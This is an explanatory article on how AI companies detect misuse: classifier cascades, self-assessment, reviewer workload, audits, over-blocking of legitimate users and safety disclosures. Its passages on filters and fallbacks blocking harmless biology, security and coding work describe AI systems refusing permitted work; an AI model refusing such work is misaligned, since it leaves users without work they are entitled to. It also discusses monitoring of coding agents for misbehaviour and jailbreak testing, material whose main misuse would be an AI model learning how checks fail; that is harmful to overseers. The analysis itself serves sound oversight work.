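Cunningham and colleagues had people try to defeat each version. The testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts against the version with the probe, five in 569,000 against the earlier cascade, and two in 226,000 against a single classifier that checked everything. These counts are too small to rank the three systems, but they give no sign that the cascades catch less than the single classifier.

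The first stage can filter by topic instead of harm. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has used a fast classifier that only determines whether content relates to biology, followed by a check that uses more compute on the content it selects. A topic filter should miss few harmful cases because it doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions, but the second stage must then also check harmless biology content, such as students' homework.

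### Ranking by severity

Self-assessment both flags and ranks conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each response, asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation.

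At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Since June 2026, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

Even a 1% false positive rate is far too high for a team that reads every flag. A service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 100,000 false flags and need more than 800 reviewers. The priority score makes the system usable because staff can read the most urgent conversations and skip most of the others.

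The 78% and 94% figures measure agreement with a stronger classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier flagged only 80% of harmful conversations, and self-assessment caught 78% of those and none of the ones it missed, the real recall would be about 62%. Some of the apparent false positives could also be harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed. The company could check this by having people judge a sample of the conversations where the two disagree.

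OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents sends people an even smaller share of cases. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. No real session reached the highest severity level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, people saw at most about one session in 20,000.

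The 1,000 cases come to about seven a day. Five people could handle them even if each case took four hours, which is enough time to investigate it properly. Many of the cases came from staff testing the monitor, so fewer than 1,000 were real incidents.

OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, along with others they had not reported. This is encouraging, but employees report what they notice, which is probably also what a monitor can detect most easily. The comparison doesn't measure how much subtle misbehaviour received a low score or no flag at all.

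OpenAI has since described a longer chain in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), with four automated layers before any human response: probes of the model's internal activity, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation.

When each layer of filtering receives only what the previous one passes on, the losses compound. If each of four layers keeps 95% of the harmful cases it receives, reviewers see only about 81% of them (0.95⁴). If each keeps 90%, reviewers see about 66%. Each layer can look good in its own test while the chain loses a third of the harmful cases, so the company needs to measure recall from end to end.

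### Matching the flags to the reviewers

A company may still have more flags than its reviewers can handle. The simplest solution is to set the threshold so that the filter flags only as many cases as they can read with some time to spare. At 85% utilisation, 50 reviewers can review 5,100 cases a day, almost exactly what Filter B produces. The company would then accept missing the 15 harmful exchanges a day that Filter B doesn't flag.

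With a cascade, the same 50 reviewers have spare capacity. The company could lower the second stage's threshold until it also passed about 5,000 flags a day, which would catch some of the harmful exchanges that stage had been dropping.

A single threshold works less well when the machine can also act on its own. The most suspicious cases aren't necessarily the ones where a person helps most. Researchers on "learning to defer" study when a machine should hand a decision to a person. The value of sending a case to a reviewer is

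value of review = expected loss if the machine decides − expected loss if the reviewer decides

If the company can review only a fixed number of cases, it should choose those with the highest positive values. If some cases take longer than others, it should compare their value per minute of review.

Suppose we assign a loss of 100 units to allowing a harmful request and a loss of 10 to blocking a harmless one. The machine takes whichever action has the lower expected loss. Reviewers judge each case without seeing the machine's score, and they correctly classify 90% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones.

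| Probability of harm | Machine's action | Loss if the machine decides | Loss if a reviewer decides | Value of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Block | 0.5 | 9.55 | −9.05 |
| 10% | Block | 9.0 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.1% | Allow | 0.1 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Reviewers help only when a request is neither almost certainly harmful nor almost certainly harmless. Sending an almost certainly harmful request to a reviewer who wrongly allows one harmful request in ten makes the outcome worse, and reviewing an almost certainly harmless one mainly adds wrong blocks.

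The answer changes if the machine allows flagged cases by default until a person acts. The request with a 95% probability of harm then has an expected loss of 95 without review, which makes it by far the most valuable one to read. A safety team therefore needs to know what will happen to unreviewed cases before it chooses which cases to review.

Capacity limits also have to be set for each period. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) divides cases into batches, such as one day's work, and limits how many each reviewer can receive per batch. Fifty people who can decide 120,000 cases in 20 working days can decide 6,000 a day, so they can't decide 12,000 in one day. *FiFAR* (2023), a fraud-detection dataset for testing such methods, includes scenarios in which some reviewers are absent and others can handle more or fewer cases than average.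 If five of the 50 reviewers are absent, the team can decide 600 fewer cases that day.

The burden of adding a case also depends on how busy the reviewers already are, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this, as does Lykouris and Weng's algorithm. Reviewers also differ in skill. Most methods learn which reviewers are good at which cases from past decisions, but the method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) learns this as the work proceeds, while keeping each person within a long-run workload limit.

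All these methods depend on the accuracy of the machine's probabilities. If it gives a dangerous request a 0.1% chance of harm when the true figure is 95%, even a perfectly calculated policy will fail to send that request to reviewers.

### Auditing what nobody reviews

The main objection to automated triage is that no person sees the harmful cases it dismisses. Tired reviewers also dismiss harmful cases, but they have at least opened them, and the company can measure how often this happens by seeding the queue with test cases. With automated triage, the reviewers' own detection rate may even improve because their queue is shorter, while the company catches less harm overall.

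The usual reply is that a company can have auditors check a random sample of the dismissed cases to estimate how many were harmful. If they judge *n* of *D* dismissed cases and find *k* harmful, the estimate is *D* × *k*/*n*.

The reply is correct in principle, but harmful cases are often too rare for a small audit to find reliably. Filter A's second stage would dismiss about 47,700 flags a day, including about 11 harmful ones, or one in 4,500. If auditors read 300 of the dismissed flags a day, they would read 6,000 in 20 working days and find one or two harmful exchanges on average. About a quarter of the time they would find none.

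When a random sample of *n* cases contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/*n*. Even if 6,000 audits found no harmful cases, the second stage could still be dismissing up to 24 harmful exchanges a day, compared with the 84 it passes on.

A team can find more mistakes with the same effort by auditing a larger share of the most suspicious dismissals. Suppose eight of the 11 harmful exchanges are in the highest-scoring tenth of dismissed flags. If auditors read 240 flags a day from that tenth and 60 from the rest, they will find about eight harmful exchanges in 20 days. Each flag audited in the top tenth represents about 20 dismissed flags, and each one audited in the rest represents about 715, so the team must weight its findings accordingly.

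Concentrating audits on higher-scoring cases leaves the low-scoring ones almost unchecked. Even if reviewers audited 1,200 low-scoring cases and found nothing harmful, that group could still contain more than 100 harmful exchanges a day. Concentrated audits suit a team that wants examples for retraining the classifier, while an even sample is better for limiting how much harm could go undetected.

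Auditors also make mistakes, and harm is even rarer in their sample than in an ordinary queue. If they recognise only 60% of harmful exchanges, the team must divide its estimate by 0.6. If they wrongly judge 1% of harmless exchanges harmful, 6,000 audits will produce about 60 false findings alongside the one or two real ones. A second person should therefore check every exchange an auditor judges harmful, and the audit needs seeded cases of its own.

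An audit of dismissed flags also needs a record of them, which a company may not have. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's weapons filters did not protect its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off logging, so finding suspicious exchanges would have required going back to the raw transcripts.

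A company can also run known harmful cases through the automated stages and count how many are still flagged at the end. This takes almost no reviewer time, so the company can test 400 or 1,600 cases if it has them. However, most known cases are known because a filter or person caught them, so they don't test for kinds of harm that everyone has missed. Finding those requires an audit of ordinary cases.

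Despite these difficulties, the objection is a better argument for auditing cascades than for abandoning them, because every filter misses some harmful exchanges. Filter B misses 15 a day among the nearly 10 million exchanges it never flags. That is about one in 670,000, too few for any audit team to find by random sampling. The cascade misses about 16, but because its first stage flags so many exchanges, 11 of those are among the 47,700 flags that the second stage dismissed, which is a small enough pool to check.

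Audits also work well for detecting large failures. If a faulty update made the second stage dismiss half the harmful exchanges it received, 6,000 audits would find about six of them, instead of one or two.

The cascade would need 21 fewer reviewers than Filter B. If the company assigned ten of them to audits, they could read 24,000 dismissed flags in 20 days and would find about five harmful ones. If they found none, the company could be fairly confident that the second stage was dismissing no more than about six harmful exchanges a day. Cutting all 21 jobs would save more money, but the company would have no good way to find out how many harmful exchanges the second stage dismisses.

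## Measuring how often legitimate users are blocked

A company can eliminate its reviewers' workload by letting the filter block requests on its own, but the filter's false flags then block legitimate users. The measured rate of these blocks depends heavily on whether the company counts requests, sessions or people.

### Requests, sessions and people

If a filter wrongly blocks a share *f* of harmless requests, and a user sends *n* independent harmless requests, then

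chance of at least one block = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Rate per request | 20 requests | 200 requests | 2,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.38% | 7% | 53% | over 99.9% |

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a day takes more than six months to send 200 requests. A coding agent may send that many to its model in an afternoon.

Session rates also need to be converted to rates per user. If a filter interrupts 5% of sessions, a user with 20 independent sessions a month has a 64% chance of at least one interruption. The per-request rate behind that 5% depends on session length. It is about 0.05% if each session has 100 requests and about 0.5% if each has ten.

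In practice, blocks are not independent. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that once something in a Claude conversation had counted as a violation, even a simple follow-up message could fail, and security researchers had to restart the session. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the filters on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 check memory, files, search results and connected tools as well as what the user types, and any of these can trigger a switch to another model. One suspicious file could therefore set off the filter repeatedly.

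Suppose a million people each send 200 harmless requests and the filter blocks 0.05% of them, which makes 100,000 blocks. If the blocks are independent, about 95,000 people are blocked at least once, nearly all of them only once. If the blocks all fall on 10,000 people who work in biology or security, each loses ten requests, or 5% of their total, even though the average block rate is still 0.05%.

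### What the 0.38% and 0.05% figures measured

Both rates in the table come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that refuse requests for help with weapons. Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the first version compared refusals with and without the classifiers in a random sample of 5,000 conversations on its free and Pro plans. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The unit was a conversation, so the 53% chance of a block applies to someone who holds 200 conversations. The increase wasn't statistically significant, and the sample is equally compatible with no increase and with one twice as large as measured.

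Cunningham and colleagues tested a later version in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real traffic without acting on it. That version flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026. Anthropic's blog post about the work describes these as harmless queries, but the paper defines the figure as the proportion of all queries refused.

The improvement between versions is also smaller than the seven-eighths drop between the two numbers. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused 0.073% of production queries, and the final design refused about a third fewer. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer, 0.038% and 0.036%, but cost much more to run.

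A refusal rate on unlabelled traffic isn't a false positive rate, because some of the refused requests are harmful. With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

refusal rate = *br* + (1 − *b*)*f*

Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of queries and catches 95% of the harmful ones. If two queries in 10,000 are harmful, the filter's false positive rate is about 0.031%. If only one in 100,000 is harmful, the rate is about 0.049%. When harmful queries are rare, the refusal rate is therefore an upper bound on the false positive rate, and often a close one.

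The refusal rate is much less reliable as a sign of whether a filter is improving. A wave of attacks raises the rate even if the filter treats harmless requests exactly as before. A filter that starts to miss attacks will have a lower rate, even though legitimate users are no better off.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose a milder kind of block for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on June 9, 2026. When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the app told the user. Anthropic said this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

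Flags were more disruptive for developers who built software on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company's report on the model's abilities and safety tests, explains that developers' flagged requests failed by default and returned a reason for the refusal. Developers could write their own code to try another model or turn on an automatic fallback. A false flag might therefore halt a developer's program when it would only give another user a slightly worse answer.

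The filters could intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and still block some professions almost completely, because they covered most requests about biology and chemistry and a wide range of security work. For example, if biologists and security staff account for 2% of sessions, and the filters intervene in 90% of those sessions and 3% of all others, the average is 4.7%.

Users soon reported that the filters were catching harmless science and AI safety research. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that the filters rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Independent testers had trouble evaluating the model. The share of test prompts rerouted to the older model varied by benchmark and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a programming test, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

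Filters with the same average flag rate can also burden different people, a difference that comparing only the averages would miss. Cunningham and colleagues set several filters to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but one of them, a linear probe, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others.

Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard meant to stop people from using the model to develop rival frontier language models. Two days later, Anthropic replaced it with a filter that visibly switches to an Opus model. The company apologised for hiding the original and warned that visible safeguards would mean more false positives. Presumably, people trying to evade a visible filter can see which requests it catches, so it has to catch more borderline requests.

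The extra false positives from a high-recall filter may be worth accepting, but they are hard to count when the filter is hidden. Users can't complain about an intervention they don't know about, and a researcher who gets a poor answer will probably blame the model. A hidden safeguard can therefore appear to have no false positives.

### Later figures for Fable 5 and 5.1

The 5% figure soon went out of date, because the cybersecurity classifier introduced when Fable 5 returned on July 1 flagged more harmless coding requests. The August update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, so a virologist might notice no change. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

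Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that it had 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The 85% figure probably repeats the August improvement, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the company deployed it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

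The 60% figure can't be used to update the original 5%, because it measures interventions per session, while the 5% is the share of sessions with at least one intervention. If a session used to contain ten interventions and now contains four, the number of interventions falls by 60%, but the session still counts toward the 5%.

Anthropic also uses "false positive" in two ways. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests that fall inside the deliberate safety margin. The August announcement counts those requests as false positives. A benign blocking rate should include them, because the user's work is legitimate whether or not Anthropic meant to block it.

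### Testing with harmless prompts

The easiest way to look for wrongful blocks is to collect prompts that seem dangerous but aren't, and count how many the system refuses. XSTest, an early benchmark from 2023, has 250 safe prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process. OR-Bench, from 2024, used language models to generate 80,000 such prompts. The tester knows in advance that the system should answer each prompt, and can give the same prompts to every system.

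Anthropic runs a test of this kind on each new model, using harmless requests about sensitive topics. In its September 2026 results, the model behind Fable 5.1 rarely refused them. But Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, the version without Fable's additional filters, so the results cover only the model's own refusals, not blocks by the filters most users encounter.

When a company offers the same model with and without a filter, ordinary capability tests can help measure how often the filter blocks legitimate work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes a footnote in which Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks on which "less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation, computer-aided design and formal proofs, and paddo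 points out that none is about cybersecurity.

Each score has a standard error of about two points, so chance could explain part of the five-point gap. The comparison also measures lost work rather than blocked requests. This is arguably closer to what users care about, since an intervention can do anything from barely affecting an answer to ruining a six-hour task.

No fixed set of prompts can show how often a company's own users are blocked. Cunningham and colleagues set both the older classifier design and one of the newer ones to refuse 0.1% of the WildChat dataset. On production traffic, the older design refused 0.073% of queries, almost twice the newer one's 0.038%.

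### Labelling live traffic

To find the rate that users actually meet, a company has to label some of its own traffic. A simple random sample is inefficient, because at a refusal rate of 0.05%, 10,000 requests contain only about five refusals. It is better to sample the blocked requests directly. When harm is rare,

benign blocking rate ≈ share of requests blocked × share of blocked requests that are harmless

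If reviewers read 400 blocked requests and find 300 harmless, the harmless share is 75%, with a margin of error of about four points, and the benign blocking rate is between 0.035% and 0.040%. Labeling the 400 requests takes 20 hours at three minutes each. Measuring the rate for biologists alone would require a similar sample of their blocked requests and an estimate of how many harmless requests they send in total.

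To measure how often Fable 5.1's filters block legitimate users, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive, such as those spent patching known flaws or responding to an incident. It then compared how much of this defensive work each model's filters would block. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly less than Fable 5's, but more than those on Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5.

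This method keeps the defenders' rate from being hidden in an average over all users, but it still misses some wrongful blocks. A sample of cybersecurity traffic is unlikely to include a physicist whose simulation sets off the cybersecurity filter. The language model that does the labelling may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, and it would then label those wrongful blocks as correct.

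Even a careful human reader can't always tell from a flagged request alone that it is benign, as when a consultant is authorised to attack a client's network. Labelled samples are therefore much better for finding misread content, such as a physics task mistaken for hacking, than for finding legitimate users whose work involves dangerous material.

### Appeals and complaints

Appeals can supply this missing information, because the user can explain the work and prove that the client agreed to it. But, as with account bans, appeals leave out users who never complain. Someone who has a single answer blocked will usually rephrase the question or give up. Fifty complaints from wrongly blocked users would mean 500 such users if one in ten complains, or 5,000 if one in 100 does.

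The users who are blocked most often may also leave, which lowers the measured blocking rate even though the filter has not improved. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

A company can test a new filter on harmless prompts before launch and use labelled traffic afterwards to estimate how often it blocks legitimate users. Appeals are most useful for finding legitimate work that both methods would class as harmful.

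### Verification as a second queue

Blocking requests outright still creates some review work when blocked users ask for an exemption. If Filter B in the illustrative service blocked requests, nobody would have to read its 5,000 false flags a day. But if one in 50 of them led to an application that took half an hour to check, the company would have 50 hours of checking a day, enough for more than eight people.

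Anthropic has such a scheme for security professionals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, has three levels of access.

| Level | Typical work | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses | Two weeks, currently longer |
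| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |

Individual applicants must have a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also provide their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices. Red Team applicants need evidence such as professional certificates, a redacted test report or a client reference. Almost everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data, although organisations that are already exempt can stay exempt for internal work.

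Someone has to check these applications, and Anthropic attributes the delays at Red Team level to high demand. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days. If each decision takes the full two weeks, an applicant who is rejected once and then accepted at this level will wait at least five weeks. Many security tests are shorter than that, so a small firm could lose the contract it wanted the access for. Firms also need a separate approval, which takes about another week, before they can use the programme for clients.

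Some users can't apply for the access they need. Individuals can apply only for the Defense level, so an independent tester whose work involves attacking networks has to apply through an organisation. A team that built security software with the coding tool Cursor found most of its prompts blocked. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, the team explains that Anthropic told it to apply through Cursor, but it couldn't find a way to do so. Cursor replied that it was working on access and would offer it first to its enterprise customers. By October, Anthropic's programme accepted applications through other platforms. Anthropic's separate scheme for life scientists was open only to US organisations in September, according to paddo.

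./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how safeguards stopped one developer's work after Claude Code found a security flaw in the developer's own product that needed a one-line fix. The developer objected to waiting several days, handing over an ID and giving up control of the data with no guarantee of approval. GLM 5.3, an openly available Chinese model, confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the result.

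This is one angry account, so it can't show how common such cases are. But Anthropic's rules allow people to patch known problems without verification, so the fix should probably have gone through. Proving that a flaw is exploitable, however, may need approval. The developer also points out that criminals can use unrestricted models without asking anyone. That argument is weaker where the restricted model is much more capable than the alternatives, but here the alternative was good enough for the job.

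Through verification, the company can learn who is asking and why, which better classifiers can't determine. One check can also prevent many later blocks, so a two-day wait may be reasonable for a full-time security worker, but it is much less reasonable for someone who needs help with a single flaw today.

Anthropic warns that approved users may still have permitted work refused. Those refusals could be some of the best evidence about false positives. The company has already checked who these users are and what they do, so a blocked request within their level of access is very likely to be legitimate. But a blocking rate for approved users would leave out everyone who was unable to apply, or unwilling to show a passport and wait.

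## Deciding what a safety report should disclose

A company that has measured its filter, reviewers and wrongful blocks must decide which results to publish. OpenAI (2026) disclosed more than most companies in its November model card for a free classifier that detects child sexual abuse images. A model card describes a model's training, intended uses and test results. Companies can find known abuse images by comparing uploads with a list of digital fingerprints, but the classifier is meant for new images, which match nothing on the list.

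### OpenAI's card for its abuse-image classifier

OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). An image flagged by the new classifier would therefore be about twice as likely to show abuse as one flagged by the existing tool.

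The drop in flags and the rise in precision are the same result expressed in two ways. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 of them showed abuse, the new one would flag 520 and find about the same 100, so precision would rise from 10% to 19%. If 400 of the 1,000 showed abuse, precision would rise from 40% to 77%. OpenAI's relative figures fit both cases, but a company needs the absolute numbers to plan staffing, because reviewers would open 420 harmless images in the first case and 120 in the second.

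The figures come from images people had uploaded, which makes them more useful than test-set results. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), the card explains why precision on a held-out test set can look very different on real traffic. The main reason is the base rate, since abusive images are much rarer in real traffic than in a typical test set. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software, connected the classifier to its review tool, Coop, for the launch.

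To estimate a classifier's precision on live traffic, people have to judge a sample of the images it flags. If two classifiers score the same uploads, these judgements also show which one finds more abuse. They don't show recall, because nobody has looked at the images that neither classifier flagged. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company's experts review content only after a classifier flags it. "Roughly the same number" therefore compares the new tool with the old one and doesn't measure how much abuse both miss.

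OpenAI measured recall on a labelled test set, and the results varied widely between groups of children. According to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the classifier caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children and between 84.5% and 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed abusive images of Black children two and a half to four times as often as those of other groups. ROOST adds that the classifier also performed worse on images of the youngest children, and that OpenAI hadn't tested it on video.

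Three companies that tried the classifier early each reported a different kind of result, so readers can't rank or combine them. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which is a precision figure for those flags only. The video-making service invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that depends on its rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is a recall figure for one type of material.

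The card has a section on fitting the classifier into a child safety system, but none devoted to how many images reviewers must judge or how long that takes. Wrongly flagged users matter too. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT warnings that remove the flagged conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, so a mistaken warning can lock an innocent person out for a day.

Outside researchers welcomed the card. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the field has relied on a few opaque classifiers whose makers published no such evidence, so nobody can tell whether those classifiers treat Black children any better. They credit OpenAI for revealing the gap and expect the company to find the cause and show improvement. One of them, Camille François, is from ROOST, so they are not entirely independent, but their article gives most space to the card's most damaging number.

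### What recent safety documents report

The table gives the main results from five recent documents by OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Document | Harm detected | Harmless cases flagged or blocked | Reviewer load |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, abuse-image classifier (November 2026) | 61.3% to 90.3% of abusive test images, depending on racial tag | Precision about twice the old tool's | 48% fewer flags |
| OpenAI, moderation model (June 2026) | One combined score per category, from 0.637 to 0.950 | No separate rate | None |
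| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 (November 2026) | Refusal boundaries changed after jailbreak resistance fell | None among the opening points | None among the opening points |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 launch (June 2026) | None in the headline figures | Filters intervene in under 5% of sessions | None in the headline figures |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | No evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | None in the summary |

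The moderation model is a free filter that developers can add to their products. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold setting. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about the share of test examples that belong to the category. The model scored 0.950 on sexual content, 0.872 on sexual content involving minors and 0.637 on threatening harassment.

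Such a score helps developers compare classifiers on the same data, but they can't use it to estimate reviewer workload. The model returns a yes-or-no flag, so it has a threshold, but the document doesn't report the recall or false positive rate at that threshold. The test data were public collections available in September 2024, and a developer's own traffic may contain a much smaller share of threatening harassment. A small company won't know how many reviewers it needs until it turns the filter on and starts receiving flags.

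Reports on whole models cover many more subjects, and they give detection more prominence than wrongful refusals or the work of reviewing flags. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the opening points of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). One is that OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after the models became less resistant to jailbreaks. Readers would also want to know how many more harmless requests the models now refuse, but none of the opening points concerns wrongful refusals or the people who review flags. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes nearly 30 pages to how easily monitors can catch the model misbehaving, but no heading in those pages refers to the people who read what a monitor flags.

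Anthropic is franker about false positives. In its Fable 5.1 card, it acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless work because it chose a wider safety margin for a more capable model. But the summary compares the filters only with those on other models, so a security team can't tell from it how often the filters will block its work. The card's contents list has entries for harm coverage and harmless requests, but none for review staff.

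A safety report can reasonably omit reviewer workload for some filters. When a Fable filter routes a request to an older model, no one has to review it first, so the benign blocking rate matters more than reviewer load. But Anthropic also bans accounts and hears appeals, and OpenAI's staff decide whether to refer a violent conversation to the police. For filters that lead to these decisions, recall measures only the initial flagging, not the review that follows.

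### Fields that already report workload

Industrial plants have had targets for alarm load for decades. In the 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators faced 275 alarms. Five years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, published its guide to alarm systems, EEMUA 191. The guide rates the average number of alarms per operator during normal running. Fewer than one every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, one every five minutes is manageable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable.

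The American standard ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, sets similar targets. About one alarm per operator every ten minutes is acceptable, and about two is the most an operator can manage. The standard also sets a target that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms. This second target is needed because a plant can have a low average over a month and still overwhelm its operators with alarms during an emergency.

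Safety teams shouldn't copy these numbers directly. Fifty reviewers on Filter B each decide about 17 cases an hour, or nearly three every ten minutes, which is above the industrial maximum, but plant operators handle alarms while running a plant, and reviewers only review cases. The form of the measure transfers better because it gives load per person, separates normal periods from bad ones, and lets plants that make different products use the same unit.

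Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening reported workload and detection together. About 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with help from AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one. In interim results for the first 80,000 women (Lång et al., 2023), radiologists made 46,345 readings with AI and 83,231 without it, a reduction of 44%. They found 6.1 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

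A 44% cut in work would mean little if the radiologists had missed more cancers. The trial checked this by counting cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the full results. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists, and cancers between rounds were 12% less common, though that difference could be chance. (Doctors call the share of cancers found "sensitivity". In screening, "recall" means asking a woman to return for more tests.)

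AI companies would find it harder to publish figures like these. Women with a missed cancer usually come back with symptoms, so screening programmes eventually learn about many of their misses, but someone who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon will not report it. Seeded test cases can show what reviewers miss, but not which real cases the filter let through.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to report, at least once a year, "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The smallest companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also report how many people they employ to moderate content in each official EU language. The law was written for services that carry users' posts, and how it applies to chatbots is less clear.

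The Act also shows how much reported figures depend on definitions. Meta, for example, has used the share of automated removals that it later reversed. That share, like any figure that depends on appeals, would fall if Meta made it harder to appeal.

### The case for disclosure by default

Under disclosure by default, a company would publish its figures for recall, wrongful blocks and reviewer workload unless it gave a specific reason to withhold one. The argument for this policy is that workload affects detection, recall alone does not show this effect, and the people who set the filter's threshold may not be the ones who do the reviewing.

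**Reviewer load affects detection.** When Filter A sends 50,000 flags a day to 50 reviewers who draw cases at random, they read 12% of the flags and miss any harm in the other 88%, however alert they are. The psychological effects of load are less certain. Students in a simulated plant ignored alarms that were usually false, but only when they couldn't check them. Air traffic controllers coped well when about half their alerts were false. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session, though the slower and faster testers may have been different kinds of people.

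A sceptical company could therefore say that its reviewers have enough time and information to handle the workload. It may be right, and seeded tests would show whether it is. Outsiders can't run those tests, so uncertainty about the effect gives them a reason to ask the company for its results.

A report that gives only recall hides the effect of reviewer workload. Two companies could use Filter A and truthfully report 95% recall, but one with 417 reviewers who never make a mistake would detect 95% of the harm, while one with 50 reviewers, who draw cases at random and read 12% of the flags, would detect 11%. Reporting precision as well would not distinguish the companies, because it is one in 527 for both. Readers also need the number of flags and the number of reviewers.

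A filter that blocks requests automatically and sends none to a reviewer creates no reviewer workload. Its recall is the detection rate, except for requests that users rephrase until they get through. The hidden burden falls on blocked users instead, so a report should start by stating what happens to flagged requests.

Even in an automated system, one good score can hide a weak layer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model on requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Versions with all the safeguards of the released product refused every request. An early version with the separate classifiers switched off rarely refused, so nearly all the refusals had depended on the classifiers. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing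 only the finished product would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, a high overall score could hide reviewers who add nothing to the filter.

The people who set a filter's threshold may not be the ones who review what it flags. This is clearest with the CyberTipline. Since 2024, a large provider that deliberately fails to report child sexual abuse material it knows about has faced a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence. A useless report made in good faith costs the provider almost nothing, but NCMEC and the police still have to deal with it.

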